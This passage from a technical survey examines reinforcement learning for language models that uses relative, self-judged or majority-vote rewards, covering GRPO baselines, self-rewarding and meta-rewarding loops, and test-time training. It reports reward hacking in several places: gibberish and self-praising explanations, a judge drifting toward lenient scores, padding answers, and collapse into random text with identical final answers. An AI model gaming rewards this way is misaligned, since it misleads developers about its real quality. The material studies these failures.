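Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that answer $y$ can expect, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total reward that the other answers can expect when $y$ is in their group. The expected update then points in the direction

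$$g_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the method. To raise the group's average reward, a method needs $\alpha=1$, so that an answer gets full credit for its effect on the others. With no baseline, $\alpha$ is 0 and that effect is ignored. GRPO and RLOO have $\alpha=-1/(K-1)$, so an answer loses credit for helping the others.

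The minus sign comes from the baseline. An answer that raises the other answers' rewards also raises the average that training compares it with, which lowers its own advantage. In effect, training scores each answer by its own reward minus the average of the others, so an answer can do well by lowering the other rewards as well as by raising its own. These differences sum to zero over the group, which makes training a zero-sum tournament. If rewards don't depend on the group, $\text{ext}(y)$ is a constant and drops out, which is the harmless case from the previous section.

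The effect is clearest with two samples per prompt. If both get the same bonus for differing from each other, GRPO cancels it by subtracting their average, so the bonus has no effect on training. With four samples, the bonus keeps a third of the weight it would need to raise the average reward. With eight it keeps three sevenths, and the share stays below a half however large the group.

The researchers tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers that people gave in many countries. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. They wanted the model to choose each option as often as people in that country did. The reward for an option was twice its share among the country's respondents, minus the fraction of the model's other sampled answers that chose it. The average reward is highest when the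 model's proportions match the survey's.

With two samples, the second term is the same for both and cancels. GRPO then rewards only an option's popularity, so if 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, it trains the model to say yes every time. The table shows the squared difference between the model's proportions and the survey's after 200 steps, on questions not used in training.

| Method | Error with 2 samples | Error with 4 samples | Error with 8 samples |
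|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The untrained model's error was 0.20, so GRPO with two samples more than doubled it. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of that model's samples gave the same answer. Training with no group baseline gave a much lower error of 0.13. Team-GRPO, the paper's corrected method, sets $\alpha$ to 1 by crediting each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward.

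In a second experiment on open-ended writing prompts, the reward combined quality and diversity. With two samples per prompt, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it slightly to 4.56. But single answers from the GRPO model scored higher on quality (9.04 against 8.51), so a developer who checked only single answers would prefer the model with less varied output.

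With in-group win rates, however, the developer wants a tournament. These win rates always average one half, so training cannot raise the average reward, and a method with $\alpha=1$ would learn nothing from them. GRPO does learn from them, and it strengthens their effect by a factor of $K/(K-1)$. The paper lists win rates as harmless when they are the only reward.

Adding a diversity bonus to win rates causes a problem, because GRPO scales the two differently. In a group of four, it makes the win rates a third stronger and a bonus based on pairwise differences a third weaker than they would be without a baseline. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use such a mixture to train models for role-play. Their judge compares random pairs of answers in both orders, and they discard any pair where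 the verdict changes with the order. They measure the diversity bonus differently, so these exact fractions don't apply. They report 30% more clusters of distinct answers on average, so a weakened bonus may still be better than none.

### Comparing is often more accurate than scoring

Comparisons discard a lot of information, but judges often rank answers more reliably when they see them side by side, which is the main reason to use them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, had a language model repeatedly score the same set of attempts at a task. Its scores for a single attempt varied about as much as its scores across different attempts. As a policy improves, its scores may also bunch together, say between 0.8 and 0.9, and GRPO then magnifies the noise when it divides by the standard deviation.

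Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, measured the benefit of comparison for machine translation. They had the same judges score translations one at a time or all together, and counted how many pairs each judge ranked correctly. In the challenge set, which contains idioms, slang and specialist terms, the correct ranking puts an expert's translation above a weaker model's.

| Judge | All tests, scored separately | All tests, scored together | Challenge set, scored separately | Challenge set, scored together |
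|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.2% | 70.1% | 51.3% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 67.7% | 47.2% | 81.8% |
| Their own 7B judge | 48.6% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 73.9% |

Part of the gap comes from ties. Judges often gave several translations the top score when they saw them separately, and a tie counts as an error if one translation is better. That is reasonable for GRPO, which learns nothing from a tie, but it means that some of the errors were ties rather than wrong rankings.

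A judge can also get much of the benefit by training on comparisons, even if it later scores answers one at a time. A Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size averaged 62.1% across all tests, close to the 64.4% of the judge that was given the translations together. Most of the difference was on the challenge set, where the reward model scored only 58.8%.

Yang and colleagues trained a translation model with each of their two judges and had another language model mark the results out of 100. For translation from English into seven other languages, the mark rose from 65.7 to 83.9 with the judge that saw the group together. It fell to 8.2 with the judge that scored translations separately, because the model often produced English instead of the target language. So a judge can give absolute scores and still fail to enforce a standard as obvious as using the right language.

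With joint judging, the best translation in a uniformly poor group may still get a high score. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding absolute quality constraints. For their own evaluation, they went back to scoring translations separately, but gave the judge a human translation to compare each one with.

### Two systems trained on their own comparisons

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained *Writing-Zero*, a model from Alibaba, in creative writing using comparisons among its own samples. For each prompt, they drew one of the model's answers at random and compared every answer with it. An answer got +1 if it won and −1 if it didn't. If the drawn answer was so strong or weak that nearly all the comparisons went the same way, they discarded the prompt.

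The researchers considered comparing new answers with a good answer from an earlier round, which would have kept the standard fixed for a while, but the policy would soon have surpassed the old answer and learned little from beating it. They chose a random answer from the current group instead, because it is always a fair match. They say this lets the policy improve "without external anchors", but the judge still anchors the ranking, because they had trained it on human preferences beforehand.

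They tracked progress with a separate reward model that agreed well with human ratings on their in-house test. Training on comparisons raised the score on that test from 1.23 to 3.84, while training the same starting model by GRPO on separate scores raised it to 2.83. The model trained on separate scores sometimes produced gibberish and added long explanations of why its answers were good. Yet it scored higher on the public benchmark WritingBench, at 8.87 against 8.29, so an outside test doesn't help if the model can exploit that too.

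On a test of creative writing, the pairwise judge agreed with human preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the model that gave separate scores, so better ranking doesn't explain the result. The model that gave separate scores had trained on far more data. Perhaps the pairwise judge was harder to exploit, though the two runs also differed in how they computed advantages. The gain from training on comparisons was smaller when Jia and colleagues started from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Human raters preferred the version trained on comparisons in 28 cases and the one trained on separate scores in 18, a lead that chance could explain, and saw no difference in the other 120.

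ArenaRL, also from Alibaba, trains agents to plan trips and write research reports. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and a judge ranks them in a knockout tournament. The system first seeds the tournament by comparing each attempt with one that the policy produced without random sampling, so that strong attempts don't eliminate each other early. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality anchor", but it changes with the policy, so it doesn't fix a standard. The knockout needs 14 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and it worked almost as well in training, with a final win rate of 32.5% against 32.9%.

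Two outside models judged the agents' answers against fixed answers from strong commercial models. In the main experiment, the ArenaRL agent won 41.8% of its travel-planning comparisons. The model it started from won 16.4%, and GRPO with a separate score for each answer didn't improve on that. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%, counting only the attempts that produced a valid report. ArenaRL produced one 99% of the time and GRPO only 17%, so the gap across all attempts is wider.

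Ranking may not account for all of ArenaRL's advantage over the GRPO runs. ArenaRL's judge was also given the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge in the GRPO runs was given only the final answer. A fairer test would give both judges the same material.

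## When the model judges its own answers

The pairwise judges in *Writing-Zero* and ArenaRL were separate from the policy. In self-rewarding, the policy also acts as the judge, so each round of training changes both.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) because developers usually freeze a reward model after training it on human preferences, so it can't improve while the policy does. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with highly ranked human answers and on 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A language model had written these judgments, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters, so the first judge was still tied to human rankings.

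Each round then has five steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score. The scoring instructions add a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The system pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and discards the pair if they tie.
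5. The model trains on the pairs, and the new version writes and judges the answers in the next round.

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which works on pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and

$$\hat r=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

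This makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it is under the reference policy. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference policy.

The judge gives absolute scores, but DPO only uses their order. Answers scoring 1, 1, 1 and 2 produce a pair just as answers scoring 4, 4, 4 and 5 do, and training treats the 2 as a good example.

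| | Seed training only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 decided the matches in the first row, and a small blind comparison by the researchers showed the same trend. Mathematics and reasoning improved least. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge its reasoning one step at a time.

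The judge did get better, but mostly before the loop began. Training on the human-ranked examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added three points. The wording of the scoring instructions also mattered a great deal. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with people 65.1% of the time with the additive scale and 26.6% with another five-point scale. (A figure so far below half probably means that many answers tied.)

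The researchers also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round. They saved the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each version's answers with the previous version's. They warned that longer answers might explain some of the gains, and left safety and reward hacking for later work.

### A judge that grows more lenient

Self-rewarding trains the model to write better answers but doesn't directly train it to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares its own judgments. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran four rounds, with seven answers to each prompt and eleven judgments of each answer. For each prompt, they took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare its judgments of that answer in pairs. They used the best and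 worst judgments as a DPO pair to train the judge. The first two rounds trained the model on both answers and judgments, and the last two only on answers.

The meta-judge soon favoured high scores, picking the higher-scoring of two judgments 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second. Both judgments were about the same answer, so this preference rewarded generous scoring rather than good work. When two judgments gave the same score, its preference for the first one also rose, from 47.79% to 87.75%.

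To see the effect on the judge, the researchers had successive versions of the model score answers written by the original. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the model writing the answers hadn't changed, the rise is leniency drift, which few studies measure so directly.

The policy still improved, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Only part of the gain came from the meta-judge, since ordinary self-rewarding with the same length controls reached 35.5%. Those controls used the shortest answer with a near-best score as the preferred answer and the longest with a near-worst score as the rejected one.

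The judge's agreement with human rankings rose and then fell back:

| | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The decline came after the researchers had stopped training the judge directly, so training the model to write answers was enough to change how it judged them. They suggest that the model's answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. Some of the change may also be noise, since the test had only 190 prompts.

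A meta-judge with the same weights as the judge is likely to share its blind spots. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases among the method's unsolved problems.

### What higher scores do to training

Whether a rise in scores matters depends on how it affects the differences between them. Suppose a judge originally scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and this order is right.

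| | A | B | C | D | Average | Chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | D over A |
| Every score rises by 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | D over A |
| Every score rises by 3, up to the maximum of 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | B, C or D over A |
| C and D swap scores | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | C over A |

A uniform rise cancels in GRPO, and self-rewarding still picks the same pair.

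Crowding at the top does affect training, because the judge no longer separates B, C and D. Self-rewarding might now use B, the second-worst answer, as its good example. In GRPO, B used to score below average and now scores above it, so training makes B more likely instead of less.

If a model is trained on its own grades and the grades rank a worse answer above a better one, the model learns to prefer the worse answer. A developer who watched only the average score would miss this, because two answers can swap places without changing the average. The same developer would worry if every score rose by one point, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same.

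Because the scale has a maximum, enough leniency will crowd the scores together near the top, even if none of them tie. If the four answers scored 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9, the order would still be right, but small errors would be much more likely to change it. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With gaps of one point, the judge would put two neighbouring answers in the wrong order about once in 5,000 comparisons. With gaps of 0.1, it would do so 36% of the time.

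*Meta-Rewarding* ran into this problem. It averaged eleven judgments because ties were common, and it reports that the drift towards high scores made it harder for the judge to tell answers apart. The judge partly compensated with scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole points.

Crowding can also happen when the judge's weights never change. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a model trained to edit clothes onto photographs of people, with an outside judge checking each image against a list of criteria. The judge marked 11% of the criteria as failed at the start and 3% when the reward peaked. The run then collapsed, and by the end the judge was marking 19% as failed. The paper concludes that the judge was inconsistent over time, but a consistent judge would also mark more criteria as failed if the images got worse. The 3% low is more informative, because with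 so few failures the scores barely distinguish one image from another.

### When the best and worst answers become alike

Even with a perfectly stable judge, training can run out of useful pairs if the policy's answers become too similar. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the scores shrank ninefold. The rejected answers had improved along with the chosen ones, and the policy's samples had become less varied.

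The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this slows learning:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The last bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. If the two answers have nearly the same internal representations in the model, these directions nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so the update vanishes as that distance goes to zero.

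In their experiment, this was closer to a slowdown than to the collapse of training they describe. The self-rewarded model's win rate against a GPT-4 model still rose every round, from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. On a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, its score peaked at 9.4 in the third round and fell to 8.8 in the fourth.

Their remedy takes the bad examples from the past and the good ones from a slightly more advanced model:

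1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the fourteen, and the chosen answer is the current model's best.
3. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores the best of them above the chosen answer, it becomes the new chosen answer.
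5. The current model trains on the updated pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Two rounds of this raised the win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which take about as much computation. Most of the benefit came from the old answers, since a version without the future model reached 29.1% after four rounds. The gain depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B went from 18.1% with ordinary self-rewarding to 35.9%, but Llama 3.1 70B went only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

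The initial model's answers only partly fix the standard. They keep the bad examples from improving, so the good examples always have something to contrast with. But the worst answer from an early model is easy to beat, and the current model still judges which answers are better. When Wang and colleagues used a separate 13-billion-parameter judge instead, both their method and ordinary self-rewarding gave better results.

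### A proof that self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer the first theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. Their model has no scoring instructions and no written judgments. The reward for an answer is simply its log-probability under the current policy:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

This is closer to rewarding confidence than to asking a model for its opinion. If training maximizes this reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the current policy, the exact solution is

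$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\lambda}.$$

Each round therefore makes likely answers more likely and unlikely answers less likely. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The wrong answer's share rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8% over four rounds.

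This run is a success by the theorem's criterion. Fu and colleagues count a policy as failing when it gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less, whether or not that answer is correct. They acknowledge that the early rounds aren't meant to fit any outside preference, and they cite experiments in which likelihood rewards beat trained reward models at reasoning. That can happen when the model's most likely answer is usually right, which majority voting also requires.

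Their measure of how unsure a policy is averages the inverse probability of its top answer over prompts:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

The quantity $\kappa_0$ is 2 if the initial policy always gives its top answer a probability of 50%, and 100 if it always gives it a probability of 1%. Fu and colleagues first show that a single round of training can't be reliable if the initial policy is too unsure. For some problems, the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce.

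For $T$ rounds, they bound the probability that the final policy gives its top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right].$$

The theorem assumes that training can produce the ideal policy. It also assumes a positive minimum confidence $c$, which is the lowest probability that any version of the policy gives its top answer on any prompt. The margin $\gamma$, the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, must be positive too.

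Only the second term in the brackets depends on the initial policy, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues take this to be why self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. But their definition of $c$ includes the initial policy, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The second term is therefore no larger than the first after one round, and further rounds can at most halve the expression in brackets. Leaving the initial policy out of $c$ would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume that later policies are confident, which is much of what it is meant to explain.

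The bound is also very weak for long answers. If a model's most likely answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The first term alone would then require more than a billion training pairs per round before the bound guaranteed anything. The result applies better to short answers, where one answer is clearly the most likely, than to the essays and advice that Yuan and colleagues trained on.

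### Do models favour their own answers?

A likelihood reward explicitly favours text the model was already likely to write. Judges that write out their scores may have a similar bias, known as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking this bias to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference on tasks where a program could check the verdicts. Twelve models judged whether code passed its tests and whether answers followed instructions such as "no commas". The researchers measured how often each judge passed failing work, then divided the rate for its own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. On code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for two of the three Gemma models. GPT-5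 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a high ratio doesn't mean a judge is often wrong. On the instructions, only two of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1. The bias was stronger when judges compared two answers directly.

Some apparent self-preference may reflect the difficulty of the questions. A model that gets a question wrong often can't recognize a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, question difficulty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

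The remaining excess preference was larger in bigger models. On one set of open-ended tasks, it was about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models, 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. For training, it hardly matters whether a judge approves its own mistakes out of bias or because it can't spot them, since the mistakes are rewarded either way.

Labels can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges weren't told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This bias is easy to avoid in a training loop by leaving out the labels. For example, the scoring instructions that Yuan and colleagues used don't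 identify who wrote the answer.

Self-preference may do less harm in self-rewarding than in a comparison between models. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so if the judge adds half a point to everything the policy writes, the bonus cancels out. But a preference for the most typical of those answers would still affect their ranking and narrow the policy round by round. The bonus could also matter in Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the current model scores its own answers against those of an earlier and a later version.

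### Freezing or refreshing the judge

The version of self-rewarding in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B to judge whether each answer is correct, so the judge can't drift. But the policy can still learn to produce whatever a frozen judge scores highly. In *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, using a frozen copy's raw scores as the reward made the policy settle too early on answers the judge scored highly. That paper's method therefore uses the scores only to adjust another reward, within limits.

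A stronger outside judge works better than self-judging, though not by a huge margin. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to carry out long tasks with apps, using a judge that wrote its own criteria and never saw whether a task had succeeded. Before this training, the model averaged 41.2% across their tests. Training raised the average to 52.1% when the model judged itself and to 55.7% when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The difference was larger for reliability. The self-judged model succeeded in all three attempts 33.7% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the model judged by GPT-5.4.

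If developers do update the judge during training, the source of its new labels matters. The best direct comparison comes from self-driving rather than language. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy with a learned critic that they updated every round. They compared the critic's estimate of the improvement with the real change in driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a city that neither the policy nor the critic had trained on. In the first round, a critic updated on true scores overstated the improvement by 0.045, and one updated on its own preferences overstated it by 0.095. When the second critic's scores determined which policies to keep, a worse policy replaced the existing one in every run.

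## When agreement between samples is the reward

In self-rewarding, the model scores each answer with a written judgment. A method that needs less compute samples several answers to a problem, uses the most common one as a pseudo-label, and rewards the answers that match it. Developers can use this method on problems without an answer key, but it doesn't check whether the most common answer is right.

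### Votes and confidence as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the same questions they then tested them on, without using the answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question:

1. The current policy writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. An answer that matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.
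4. GRPO trains the policy on 32 of the 64 answers.

If 20 of those 32 answers match, the group's average reward is 0.625. Before any division by the standard deviation, the matching answers get an advantage of +0.375 and the others get −0.625. Each reward depends on the rest of the group, so the proof that subtracting the average is harmless doesn't apply.

Rewarding agreement between samples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model also did better than the starting model's majority vote, which Zuo and colleagues had expected to be a ceiling because it supplies the labels.

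Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and call it Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). They mostly train on large sets of problems and test on different ones.

Confidence rewards measure how sure the model was while it wrote an answer, so they don't need a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with the four confidence rewards below. Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token it wrote, $T$ is the answer's length, $U$ is the uniform distribution and $H$ is entropy.

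| Reward | Formula | What scores highly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | Next-token distributions far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Little uncertainty at each token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1T\sum_t\log p_t(y_t)$ | Tokens that were likely on average |
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | A likely answer as a whole |

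### Why the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues derive what a vote does to a single question. Suppose that in round $k$ training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The reward is 1 for answers that match the majority and 0 for the rest, so training multiplies the matching answers' probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales everything to sum to one. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer, then

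$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. The update doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the 40% answer is wrong and the correct one starts at 35%, the correct one falls to 21%, 10% and 4%.

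Real training takes one small step per round, so it covers only part of this distance. The derivation also assumes that the majority answer stays the same and that the reference policy is updated to the current policy each round. With a frozen reference policy, the penalty would stop the increase at 64% when $\beta=1$. But Shafayat and colleagues used $\beta=0.001$, which would make the factor $e^{1000}$, so even a frozen reference policy would barely limit the increase.

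Drawing more samples doesn't correct a wrong majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 73% of the time with nine samples and about 95% of the time with 65. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 27% and 5%, so adding samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sampling noise, which shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, from a wrong underlying majority, which remains and generally can't be detected without outside supervision. Their method therefore addresses only the noise, by making more cautious updates when the vote is close.

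### Keeping pace with true labels, then collapsing

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, once with votes and once with the true answers. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about equally fast in both runs. The run with votes peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly. At its peak, the run with votes had about doubled the starting model's accuracy and reached 75% of the other run's final performance.

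As accuracy fell, the reward jumped towards its maximum, and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped too. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the model had greatly improved. It had begun to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This policy is optimal for the reward because samples that always end in the same answer always agree.

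Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, reproduced the collapse with Qwen3-4B-Base on another set of maths problems. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 61.5% before training to a peak of 79.2%, then fell to 47.5% by the end. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and found that performance rose and then fell with all five rewards. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

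The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly. The probability reward led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. The two entropy rewards average over tokens instead, so the model could raise its score by padding answers with predictable, repetitive text.

He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy. They checked whether the model's most likely answer, found by always taking the most probable next token, was correct. Training turned two wrong answers right and one right answer wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start.

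How soon training collapses depends heavily on the model. When votes were the reward on DAPO, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards stayed accurate throughout. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. To choose which model to train, He and colleagues therefore suggest testing each candidate with a short, aggressive run that uses votes as the reward. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training every candidate on true answers.

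### Why wrong votes can still help

A model trained on majority votes can beat the starting model's majority vote because questions share the model's parameters. It couldn't if votes only strengthened each question's leading answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much a question's own label affects the model's output on that question. At practical batch sizes, the label accounted for less than 1% of the change, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

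A wrong label therefore matters mainly if many wrong labels push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues found that this didn't happen in five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

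They also deliberately added errors to true labels. Randomly flipping 20% of the rewards left the direction of the average update unchanged. They then flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was slightly negative. So a judge that makes frequent but random mistakes can do less harm to training than one with a consistent bias.

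He and colleagues saw the same effect in an extreme case. They trained on 32 problems whose majority votes were almost all wrong, and accuracy on two other maths tests still improved.

Even so, true answers gave better results in Wilson and colleagues' runs. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when votes set the reward, and to 84.5% when true answers did. The errors also added up slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would. Twenty steps is far too few to reach the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, when the model's mistakes had become nearly identical across problems.

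### Why more problems make collapse more likely

Training on more data made collapse more likely here, although it usually makes training safer. He et al. trained on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

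Test-time training on a few dozen questions is fairly safe, partly because a small set can stop providing a training signal. Once all the samples for each of 32 problems agree, every advantage is zero and training stops by itself. This doesn't explain why training on a large set drives the model towards giving the same answer to every question.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model with $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

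$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ is a parameter that affects only this problem, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. In a real model, $v$ could be a general preference for a certain number. With groups of three, a vote pushes a problem's log-odds by $F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of +. The push always favours the answer that is already ahead. With learning rate $\eta$, each problem then changes at the rate

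$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems.

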